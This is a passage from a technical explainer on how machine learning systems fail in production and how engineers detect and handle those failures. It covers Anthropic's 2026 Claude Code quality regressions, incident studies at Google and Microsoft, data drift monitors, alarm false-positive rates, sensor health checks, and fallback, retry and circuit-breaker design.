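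The earliest change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long before answering that the program seemed frozen. In this case, Anthropic's tests had detected a slight loss of performance, which the company judged acceptable in exchange for much shorter waits. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change.

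A second change was meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude continued to edit files and run commands but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen to do so. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated changes hid it from Anthropic's own staff.

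The last change was an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing showed no harm, but after users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

The table gives the dates for all six changes on Anthropic's own services.

| Change | Dates | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August – 16 September 2025 | 42 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
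| Wrong setting on TPUs | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 | Foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August – 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 | Answers that failed unpredictably |
| Lower default effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | A less capable agent |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | Forgetfulness, usage limits reached sooner |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 – 20 April 2026 | 4 | Lower coding quality |

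Users' complaints prompted both investigations, and Anthropic says that both times the complaints were hard at first to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. After the second investigation, the company tested whether its models could have caught the deletion bug in code review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change contained the bug. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the newer model would raise on ordinary changes.

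LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for silently degrading the product for seven weeks, and argues that developers need information during an incident instead of a detailed explanation afterwards. "Silently" is unfair to the change in effort, which Anthropic announced in a message inside the program. But the larger complaint is reasonable, because a developer whose agent starts forgetting things may spend days looking for the fault in their own prompts.

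Early information can also be too optimistic. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed a fix for each cause and saw no ongoing problems. According to the later postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until as late as 16 September. Few requests may still have been misrouted by then, but a customer who read the log and still got poor answers might have ruled out the real cause.

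### Counts of causes at Google and Microsoft

Companies publish only some of their postmortems, so a company's full incident record is a better guide to which causes are most common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that prepares data and trains models continuously. They conclude that most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline running across many computers.

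Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, describes a review in which 60 of 96 failures, or about 63%, had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler making a mistake or a program combining data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), a Google engineer, gives different figures for the same review in her talk *Demystifying ML in Production*. She reports that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems.

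These figures conflict less than they appear to. Huyen's count leaves 36 failures, or 38%, related to machine learning, and a stricter definition of "inherent" could reduce that to 30%. McGlohon's two percentages don't have to add up to 100, because Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether it was related to machine learning and, separately, by whether it was related to distributed systems. An outage could be both or neither, and if none were both, 30% were neither. On any of these counts, machine learning itself caused well under half of the outages, which supports Vardhan's claim that most failures start in the systems around the model, at least for this one pipeline.

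Failures that are not specific to machine learning may still be within the developer's control. Google, for example, owned the scheduler as well as the model. The review covers outages that somebody noticed and recorded, which favours obvious ones. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) says that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first detected in public. Huyen likewise warns that failures specific to machine learning, though fewer, can be more dangerous because they are hard to detect.

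*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures from Microsoft. It covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Of the serious incidents examined in depth, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid answers. The last group contains the silent failures, and users were often the ones who reported them.

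In the wider set of incidents, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and their incidents took 1.7 times as long to resolve. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may be because they were new rather than because they used AI.

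A person may notice a failure before a monitor detects it. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past hour. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests, so this monitor would not have raised an alarm even if every misrouted request had produced an error message.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed 156 severe incidents in the systems that run language models at Microsoft. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that computes the answers, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Automatic monitors detected about 74% of the incidents, compared with the 62% implied by the earlier study's figure for AI services. The difference doesn't prove that detection has improved, because the newer study covers only severe incidents, which are more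 likely to trigger an alarm. Only about 28% of the incidents needed an urgent code change. Engineers resolved many of the others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity.

Microsoft's policy limited what its researchers could publish, so Chen and colleagues give percentages and "time units" instead of the actual numbers. They report that invalid answers made up 14.5% of the serious incidents, but not how many such incidents occurred each year or how many customers each one affected.

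### Unstable inputs and data cascades

Google engineers described the weakness behind the Cloudflare outage long before it happened. Laszlo, in *Article Review*, summarises a warning in an early Google paper that changes in the outside world can make models or their inputs behave in unintended ways. In their 2015 paper on hidden technical debt, Sculley and colleagues called an input whose behaviour changes over time an *unstable data dependency*. This can happen when the input comes from another model that somebody retrains, or when a different team owns it. They also noted that standard programming tools can trace a program's code dependencies, but that comparable tools for data were rare. At Cloudflare, the unstable input was a list of column names, which an engineer could easily have thought of as a fixed part of the system.

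Both papers drew on experience inside a large technology company, where engineers who depend on an input can usually at least find out who owns it. Many developers have less control. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The participants were building AI for uses such as healthcare, farming and road safety in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The paper uses the term *data cascade* for a chain of events in which a problem with data leads to further harm later. In the interviews, 92% of the participants reported at least one data cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project.

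The most common kind of failure, which 29 of the 53 people described, began with the physical world. In India, a model for detecting traffic violations failed after rain and wind slightly moved the cameras. A model that looked for landslides by comparing before-and-after images could mistake clouds, new houses or fresh vegetation for a landslide. A drop of oil or water on a medical image could create a blur that looked like cancer. Developers had often trained their models on clean data collected under controlled conditions, so these problems usually appeared only after release, and some took two or three years to emerge.

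People caused other cascades without changing the model. A wildlife project needed a location every five minutes, but field workers often forgot to change a setting in their GPS app, so it recorded one every hour. In a medical robotics project, collaborators changed the structure of the data without understanding how others used it, and the team lost four months of recordings. Unlike the Indian developers, who could not control the wind, the robotics team could have agreed on a procedure for such changes. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that early action can often prevent cascades, but note that developers who depend on outside partners and have little money rarely manage to prevent them.

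The 92% figure is a share of people, not of projects or models, so a developer with one bad experience in ten projects counts the same as one whose every project failed. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts and asked them specifically about data quality. People also remember a project that collapsed better than one with a small, quickly fixed error, and they may prefer to blame the data for a failure that had several causes. Because of the pandemic, the researchers could not watch the participants at work to check their accounts.

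Anonymity gives the interviews one advantage over postmortems. Sambasivan and colleagues removed names and other identifying details, and some participants described complete failures and abandoned projects. A start-up that needs more funding has little reason to publish such a story under its own name.

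## Monitoring the interfaces

Simple checks on incoming data would have caught some of these failures within hours. The wildlife project needed a location every five minutes and got one every hour, so a program that counted records could have raised an alarm on the first day. Cloudflare could have counted the features in its file before sending it to every machine. These checks run at the interface, where data enter or leave the model, and most require no knowledge of the model.

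### Six kinds of check

The checks below run from the shallowest to the deepest. Each one catches a fault that the check above it misses.

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and age | An overnight update that never ran | Dates that arrive on time, but in microseconds instead of nanoseconds |
| Format and type | Those dates, if the check includes the stored type | A switch from seconds to milliseconds, both whole numbers |
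| Range and units | A visit of 40,000 seconds | A thermometer that reads two degrees high |
| Distribution | That thermometer, if the daily average is normally steadier | Two patients' blood results swapped, which leaves the overall figures unchanged |
| Agreement with an independent source | The swap, if a blood group contradicts an earlier record | Snow that blocks the camera and the lidar together |
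| Outcomes once known | The blocked sensors, once a driver has had to brake | An honest payment blocked as fraud, whose outcome the bank may never learn |

Data can arrive on time and still be out of date. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a pipeline that fails to refresh its summary of customers' activity and keeps delivering the old one. To detect this, they record the summary's age alongside the data. They also record whether each lookup in another table succeeded, because a zero filled in after a failed lookup looks the same as a real one.

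*Planning for Mistakes* gives an example of an independent check on a model that controls a train's speed. A separate safety controller reads a gyroscope and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. The controller needs no information about the right speed, and a fault in the model's inputs does not affect the gyroscope. Tesla's degradation detection was not independent of the driving software, because both relied on the same cameras. AI agents are also poor substitutes for an outside check, because they often accept wrong values from their tools.

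Outcomes are the most direct evidence that a model has got worse, but they can take months to arrive. In the meantime, the bank can monitor the model's outputs. If the model normally blocks 1% of payments and suddenly blocks nearly all of them, an hourly count will show it. The count would have caught the logistic regression's failure but perhaps not the decision tree's, whose scores still looked plausible.

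### Schemas and data agreements

Engineers usually combine the shallower checks in a *schema*, a list of what each field should contain. For the bank's time field, the schema might require a whole number of seconds between 0 and 3,600 and allow no empty values. A program checks each new batch of data against the schema and reports any mismatch. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) explains that Google treats data as carefully as the algorithm because errors in the input can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy. In the paper's approach, an engineer who gets an alarm either repairs the data or, if the change is legitimate, such as a new payment method, updates the schema.

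The program can test the type and the range directly, but it has to infer the unit from the size of the numbers, because "in seconds" is only a note to human readers. This works for a thousandfold change but fails for a small one. Also, if engineers derive the permitted range from a month in which a sensor was broken, the schema will accept the broken readings and may reject the correct ones after a repair.

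A schema at the receiving end detects a change only after it has happened. The two teams can prevent more failures with a data contract, in which the producer promises what each field means, how often it will update the data and how much notice it will give of changes. The contract works best if the producer runs the schema as part of its own tests. The engineer who switched the bank's web log to milliseconds would then have seen a test fail before releasing the change, along with the name of the team to call.

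A producer can't make an agreement with users it doesn't know about. A company can require every program to register before it reads a shared log, though this slows down quick experiments. Agreements between organizations depend on bargaining power. A hospital can ask its software supplier for a month's notice of new codes, while a small website can do little to get the same notice from Cloudflare.

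### Measuring a change in distribution

Lenders widely use a measure called the population stability index (PSI) to compare recent data with a reference period. They sort the values into bins and compute

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of the reference data in bin $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of the recent data. Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A common rule is to raise an alarm at 0.2.

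Suppose a faulty timer on one brand of phone makes some visits to the bank's payment page look longer than they were.

| Time on page | Reference | Today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 20 to 40 seconds | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 40 to 90 seconds | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Over 90 seconds | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The PSI is 0.13, too low to trigger an alarm, even though at least 15% of visits have moved to a higher bin. A switch to milliseconds would put practically every visit in the top bin. The PSI uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software has to assign a tiny share to each empty bin. If that share is 0.01%, the PSI is about 6.9.

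PSI can also rise by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, using ten bins and no real change. The PSI monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. This happens because 50 records leave only about five per bin. When the reference period is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of records. For 50 records that is 9/50, or 0.18 for each feature, so with 14 features at least one will nearly always exceed 0.2.

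Singh also tested whether five monitors could detect a real change. The data arrived at 200 records a day for ten days, and the ages in it gradually rose by up to 5 or 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single feature. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones. Two others, least-squares density difference and maximum mean discrepancy (the distance that Gao and colleagues used to compare hosted models), compare all the features at once.

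| Monitor | False-alarm days in 30 | Days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Days with an alarm, 20-year shift | Delay, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 days |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 days |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 days |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | 0% | 0% | No detection |

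The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best overall, though it took more than seven days to detect the smaller shift. Singh attributes the complete failure of maximum mean discrepancy to its default settings, which are not sensitive to a change in one feature.

Singh reports that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of features, greatly reduces false alarms. This is doubtful because the figures in the paper's tables are identical with and without the adjustment. At the usual 5% level, a single test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but none of the three adjustable monitors exceeded 0.6 days. Singh may have applied the stricter threshold to both sets of results by mistake, which would make those monitors' false-alarm figures too favourable.

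### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare, as in the earlier example of a car that warns its driver of poor visibility. Suppose a monitor with the same error rates checks the bank's data every hour, so it catches 95% of faults and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the hours without one. If one hour in a thousand has a fault, the chance that an alarm is right is

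$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. In a 30-day month the bank gets about seven false alarms and, on average, less than one correct one. An engineer could live with that, but a bank that runs such a monitor on each of 100 fields gets about 720 false alarms a month, or one an hour.

Better monitors help, but most of their alarms can still be false. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that had 2.1 times the share of correct alarms of an earlier method in a case study at a large technology company. If the bank's 9% rose by the same factor, more than four in five alarms would still be false.

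Requiring two alarms in a row can help far more. If the checks are independent and faults last long enough, the monitor catches 0.95², or about 90%, of faults, while the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01², or one in 10,000. About 90% of alarms are then correct. But false alarms often have lasting causes, such as a public holiday. If half of them persist into the next hour, the false-alarm rate falls only to 0.5% and just 15% of alarms are correct. Waiting for the second check also delays the alarm by an hour.

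Grouping related alarms into one notification reduces the work, because a change to the web log may set off alarms on 30 fields at once. But it can also lower the share of notifications that are correct. Suppose 100 faulty hours in 100,000 come from 20 faults of five hours each. After grouping, the bank gets about 20 correct notifications instead of 95. If the 999 false alarms are all isolated, grouping leaves them as they are, and the share of correct notifications falls from 9% to 2%. The size of a group helps distinguish real faults from false alarms, since 30 simultaneous alarms are much less likely to be chance than one.

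Severity levels use such differences. The bank could wake an engineer only for large groups or extreme values and put the rest on a list for the morning. If the urgent level catches 60% of the faulty hours and gives a false alarm in one good hour in 10,000, it produces 60 correct alarms and 10 false ones in 100,000 hours, so 86% of urgent alarms are correct. The morning list holds the other 35 correct alarms and 989 false ones. If nobody reads it, the bank is in effect ignoring those faults.

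### When a shift does no harm

Inputs often change without making predictions worse, so a drift alarm can be correct and still not matter. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes this point about models that filter abusive messages, and Leest and colleagues make it about business data in general. They also show why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect on predictions.

In their example, a music service predicts which customers will cancel, and recorded listening falls. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a failed lookup may have filled their listening counts with zeros, and they are no more likely to cancel than before. The distribution check gives the same result in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the lookup.

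Leest and colleagues therefore estimate the harm by experiment. They take older records with known outcomes, damage them in the way the monitors report and run the model on them. If 60% of ages are missing today, for example, they delete ages from the older records until 60% are missing. They also give more weight to past customers who resemble today's. On the music service's data with missing values, assuming that accuracy had not changed would have produced an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting the customers by a standard method cut the error to 4.9 points, and the combined method cut it to 3.0.

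They then followed the model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults and outcomes that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a lookup of customer profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed list of payment types did more damage. In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the model's score on the chosen measure. The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled for unknown reasons. For the main tests, the researchers assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly, which is optimistic.

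Other researchers design alarms to respond only to harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's error exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. With a normal error of 5% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the error must exceed 7%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that does not need to know the actual outcomes and is designed not to raise an alarm during harmless shifts. By contrast, the monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tracks whether predicted probabilities match what happens, and it can raise an alarm even when the match improves.

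The objection is a good reason not to treat drift as proof of failure and not to switch off a model automatically whenever its inputs change, but it is a weaker reason to stop checking for drift. Without those checks, the music service would wait 37 days to learn about a broken lookup, and a fault that doesn't harm current customers may harm later ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which tested monitors on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, reports that steady performance doesn't rule out drift.

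### Retraining after a detected shift

Some hospitals may want to retrain a model as soon as a monitor detects a shift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor compared a classifier's outputs on new and old patients, so it tended to ignore input changes that didn't affect a prediction. It used maximum mean discrepancy, which missed every shift in Singh's test but performed best here, perhaps because it compared a model's output instead of 14 separate features.

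The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage, but it detected changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests. Among other effects, these changes lowered the model's AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The model was therefore affected more by a change in doctors' habits than by a change in the laboratory's method.

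The length of the comparison period also affected whether the researchers detected a shift. They found none when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but a moving 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A short window reveals a brief change, but it contains fewer patients, and with fewer patients Singh's PSI monitor gave false alarms every day.

Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. This is hard to believe, because the unchanged model would then have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, yet the paper gives scores of 0.77 to 0.87 for four of the five groups of diagnoses it lists, on test data from 2019 and 2020. Either the model did far worse for a few months or the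 figure is a misprint. The researchers also chose the best settings by trying many on past records, and the main article gives no false-alarm rate.

Retraining is the wrong response to a broken feed. If the bank had retrained its fraud model on milliseconds, the model would have worked until somebody switched the feed back to seconds, and then failed again. An engineer should first check whether the world has changed or only how it is recorded, a step that automatic retraining skips.

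### Sensors that check themselves

A schema check can't detect dirt on a lens, so a car or a security camera has to check the quality of its images. In road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), an object detector's accuracy score fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity of 12 problems in a single image, from fog to compression damage. Each severity $s_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and the camera's health is

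$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is larger for more dangerous problems. A covered lens has $k = 1.84$, so a severity of 0.3 gives $H = 0.7^{1.84} \approx 0.52$. Aher classes anything below 0.6 as critical. Compression damage of the same severity has $k = 0.76$ and gives 0.76, which counts as degraded. A plain average over the 12 problems would have given 0.975 in both cases and reported a healthy camera.

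In tests on seven kinds of problem, the health score fell below a warning level of 0.8 before a standard object detector failed. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, so the warning time depends on how quickly the problem worsens. Fog that thickens from nothing to the maximum over ten minutes would leave nearly five minutes of warning, but mud that hits the lens in a tenth of a second would leave about a twentieth of a second. The network learned from images with artificial damage, though Aher reports that it also worked on real images of fog, rain and snow.

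Real damage is hard to label consistently for training. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that different annotators may assign different levels to the same dirt on a lens. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) avoids the problem by training a lidar monitor only on normal data. The monitor learns to reconstruct normal sequences and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of trouble. The vehicle then chooses lidar or radar to work out its position, depending on the lidar's condition.

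Simpler methods can work within narrow limits. The method in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) compares the brightness and fine detail in each security camera image with those in recent clean images. In one stress test it could catch 92.5% of events with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. On real video it caught 67% of the covered-lens cases within its stated scope but only 1.6% of those outside that scope. It raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 sequences in which the camera had moved, so it would probably not have helped the Indian traffic project whose cameras shifted in the wind.

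Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of real video. That test was too short to show that false alarms are rare, because a detector that averaged one every three hours would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in that time. Two features of their detector would be useful in other monitors. It sends one notification for each event, however long the event lasts, and it never adds a suspect image to its reference. Without the second feature, a monitor that updates its reference automatically will soon accept a covered lens as normal.

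### What an operator has to see

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it in time. Suppose a train's obstacle camera fails 30 seconds before the train reaches a level crossing. The monitor takes 10 seconds to confirm the fault, the operator takes 8 seconds to understand the message, and the brakes need 15 seconds to stop the train. The total is 33 seconds, 3 too many. If the message reads "Camera blocked, brake now" instead of an error code, and the operator understands it in 3 seconds, the train stops with 2 seconds to spare. Confirming the fault reduces false alarms but uses a third of the available time, so designers may have to accept more false alarms from a train's monitor than from a bank's.

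The display should therefore show what has failed, what the system is still doing and what the person must do, with any deadline. The cause matters because, as Aher points out, two cameras with the same health score may need different responses. Fog affects the whole view and calls for a lower speed, whereas somebody can wipe a dirty lens. A map of the unreliable areas of the image can also show whether they cover the track or only the sky.

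A warning about stale data should appear next to the number it affects. If a hospital's laboratory feed failed four hours ago, a nurse who sees a sepsis risk of 5% should also see that it is based on old blood results. She won't see a warning on a separate technical screen. She also needs to know which patients the failure affects and whether to phone the laboratory or rely on her own examination.

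Interruptions should be rare, because people who get too many start to dismiss them unread. *Planning for Mistakes* distinguishes prompts, which demand a response, from annotations, which add information to what a person is already looking at. A slightly old blood result could appear in grey with its timestamp, while a complete loss of the feed might justify a prompt.

The display also has to show that the monitoring program is running, because a screen without alarms looks the same whether every check has passed or the program has crashed. Showing the time of the last completed check is enough to distinguish the two, if it updates often enough for people to notice when it stops.

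## Fallback logic and how it fails

When a monitor reports a fault, the system needs a *fallback*, which is what it does when it can't use or trust its normal input, model or connection. Each common fallback is safe in some conditions and harmful in others.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | The fault is brief and repeating the action does no harm | The service is overloaded, or a second attempt would pay a bill twice |
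| Use the last good version | The real value changes slowly | The value is out of date within seconds, like a car's position |
| Use a default | The default leads to a harmless action and carries a label | The default looks like a real measurement |
| Switch to a simpler model or a second supplier | The backup doesn't need whatever failed, and someone has tested it under full load | The backup shares the failed input, network or cloud |
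| Decline to answer | The user can get an answer elsewhere in time | The user takes silence as good news |
| Ask a person | Requests are few, and the person has enough time and information | Many systems ask at once, or the decision takes seconds |
| Stop | The system harms nobody while it stands still | Other people need it to move or keep working |

How long the last good version of the data stays usable depends on how fast the true values change. A patient's blood group from last year is still right, but a blood sugar reading from two hours ago may not be. Cloudflare ended most of its outage by restoring an earlier feature file, which was still recent enough to work. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't use its position from ten seconds ago, because it has moved 139 metres since then.

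The right default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the bank's fraud model is unreachable for an hour, during which 10,000 payments arrive and 10 of them are fraudulent. Blocking everything would stop those 10 but also turn away 9,990 honest customers. Approving everything looks better, at least until criminals notice the outage. The bank could also approve small payments and hold large ones for review, since it can release a held payment later. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that when people can reverse an action, the harm from a mistake may be minor or temporary.

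### Timeouts and retries

A system that waits for a reply needs a time limit. According to AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon's engineers first choose what share of healthy requests they can accept cutting off, such as 0.1%. They then set the limit at the time within which the other service answers 99.9% of requests, for example 800 ms. A much longer limit ties up memory and connections while the client waits. A limit that is too short can turn a slight slowdown into an outage, because every request times out and the client sends it again. Limits for language models need extra care, since one that suits a one-word answer would cut off a long report.

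Retrying works well for brief, random faults. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failure, three attempts will all fail only once in a thousand times. But when overload causes the failure, each retry adds to the load. In an example from AWS, a request passes through five layers of services to reach a database, and each layer tries three times. If the database starts to fail, it can receive $3^5 = 243$ queries for every original request. Amazon's engineers therefore generally prefer to retry at a single layer.

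Clients can also wait longer after each failure, up to a maximum. The wait before retry number $n$ is then

$$w_n = \min(c,\; b \times 2^{\,n-1})$$

where $b$ is the first wait and $c$ is the cap. With $b = 1$ second and $c = 20$ seconds, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 20 seconds. Engineers call this capped exponential backoff. They add a random element, which they also call jitter, because clients that fail together would otherwise return together. If 8,000 clients all wait exactly four seconds, the service gets 8,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and eight seconds, it gets about 1,000 a second.

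Even so, clients could keep retrying forever. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends limiting the number of retries or the total time. Without a limit, a backlog can build up and keep the service down after the original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. A client can also have a budget of tokens and spend one for each retry. If a client making 1,000 requests a second has used up its tokens and regains five a second, its retries add 0.5% to the load during a complete outage, whereas retrying every request once would double it. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota as part of the default mode in Amazon's current client software.

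A timeout doesn't prove that the action failed. A bank may have made a transfer but the confirmation got lost on the way back. Retrying the transfer is safe only if the bank's service recognises the duplicate, for example because the client sends the same reference number with every attempt. Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Requests that only read data usually are, but an agent that retries a flight booking could easily book two flights.

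### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a program that stops calls to a failing service. It counts recent failures and, once they pass a threshold, returns an error instead of making the call. This avoids wasting resources on calls that are bound to fail, and can keep a website working without an optional feature.

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that large services often fail only in part. He describes a database split into three by the first letter of the customer's name. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the part for A to H, while Jane and Tracy can still use the other two. Suppose each part gets a third of the calls and every call to the first part fails. A breaker that trips when 30% of calls fail cuts off Jane and Tracy as well, and one set to 50% never trips. To do better, the breaker would have to predict whether each call will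 work, but the client usually knows too little about the service to do that. A hosted model could fail in the same way if its servers for long inputs were overloaded while those for short inputs worked normally.

AWS also says that circuit breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery, and it prefers to limit retries with tokens. This isn't independent support for Brooker's view, since Brooker is an AWS engineer. The objections matter less for an optional feature such as suggested email replies, because people can still write their own if a breaker wrongly switches it off.

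### Two suppliers and one cloud

A company that rents a model can arrange for a second supplier to take over when the first is down. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

or 0.0001% of the time, which is 2.6 seconds in a 30-day month. If both rest on the same cloud and the cloud causes all their outages, they are down together 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes a month. The second supplier then adds nothing. Engineers call this a *shared-cause failure*.

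A small overlap spoils most of the benefit. If the cloud causes only a tenth of each supplier's downtime, both suppliers are down at once about 0.01% of the time, or 4.4 minutes a month, which is a hundred times the figure for independent suppliers. The company would gain more by moving one supplier to another cloud than by finding a slightly more reliable supplier.

Redundancy protects even less against wrong answers. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that copies of a program fail on the same inputs, that separately written versions often contain similar bugs, and that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. A second fraud model that also receives milliseconds instead of seconds would not help the bank.

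### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallback, Jacob Gabrielson writes in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He uses the word in a narrower sense, to mean a different mechanism that achieves the same result. He accepts failover, which sends a request to another copy of the same service. On his blog, A Nickel's Worth (2019), he says the article grew out of a 2006 internal Amazon document.

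His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds, which came from a supply chain database. The database couldn't handle the traffic, so each web server got a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. The direct queries locked up the database, and since every web server process was waiting for it, the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have hidden shipping speeds from customers.

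An ordinary test would probably have missed this. Suppose each of 100 web servers has a cache that answers 99% of its queries. If an engineer switches off one cache, the load on the database roughly doubles, which the database may well handle. If all 100 caches fail, the load rises a hundredfold.

Gabrielson concludes from such cases that fallback code runs so rarely that a bug can stay hidden for years, by which time its programmers have forgotten how the code works. The fallback also starts when other things are already failing. He asks why anyone would keep a worse method for emergencies instead of making it the main method, if it really is more reliable.

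AWS suggests that a service run its main and backup methods continuously and choose between their answers at random, so that engineers notice if either one breaks. The bank could send 1% of its payments through its backup rules every day. If it handles 100,000 payments a day, and the rules wrongly block 2% where the model wrongly blocks 1%, this would wrongly block about 10 more payments a day. The bank would then know whether the rules still work and how accurate they are, but not whether they can handle all 100,000 payments.

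The other response is to simplify the main method so that it needs a backup less. Amazon's cloud, for example, sends login credentials to each server well in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so the servers can keep using them if the delivery system breaks. A related pattern is to do the same amount of work whether or not anything has failed, so that a failure adds no load. For example, a system can always send a request to three servers and need only two answers. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) credits this "constant work" pattern to Colm MacCárthaigh, another Amazon engineer.

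Gabrielson's case against fallback is convincing for systems in which the backup adds load to a shared resource. But his evidence is the company's experience and a detailed account of one outage, and he doesn't count the times a fallback worked unnoticed. His advice is also harder to follow outside a data centre. He recommends letting the calling program handle an error where possible, but a car in fog has no calling program. He does accept that an airport needs staff with whiteboards when its display boards fail, even if the whiteboards work badly.

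### The Simplex design

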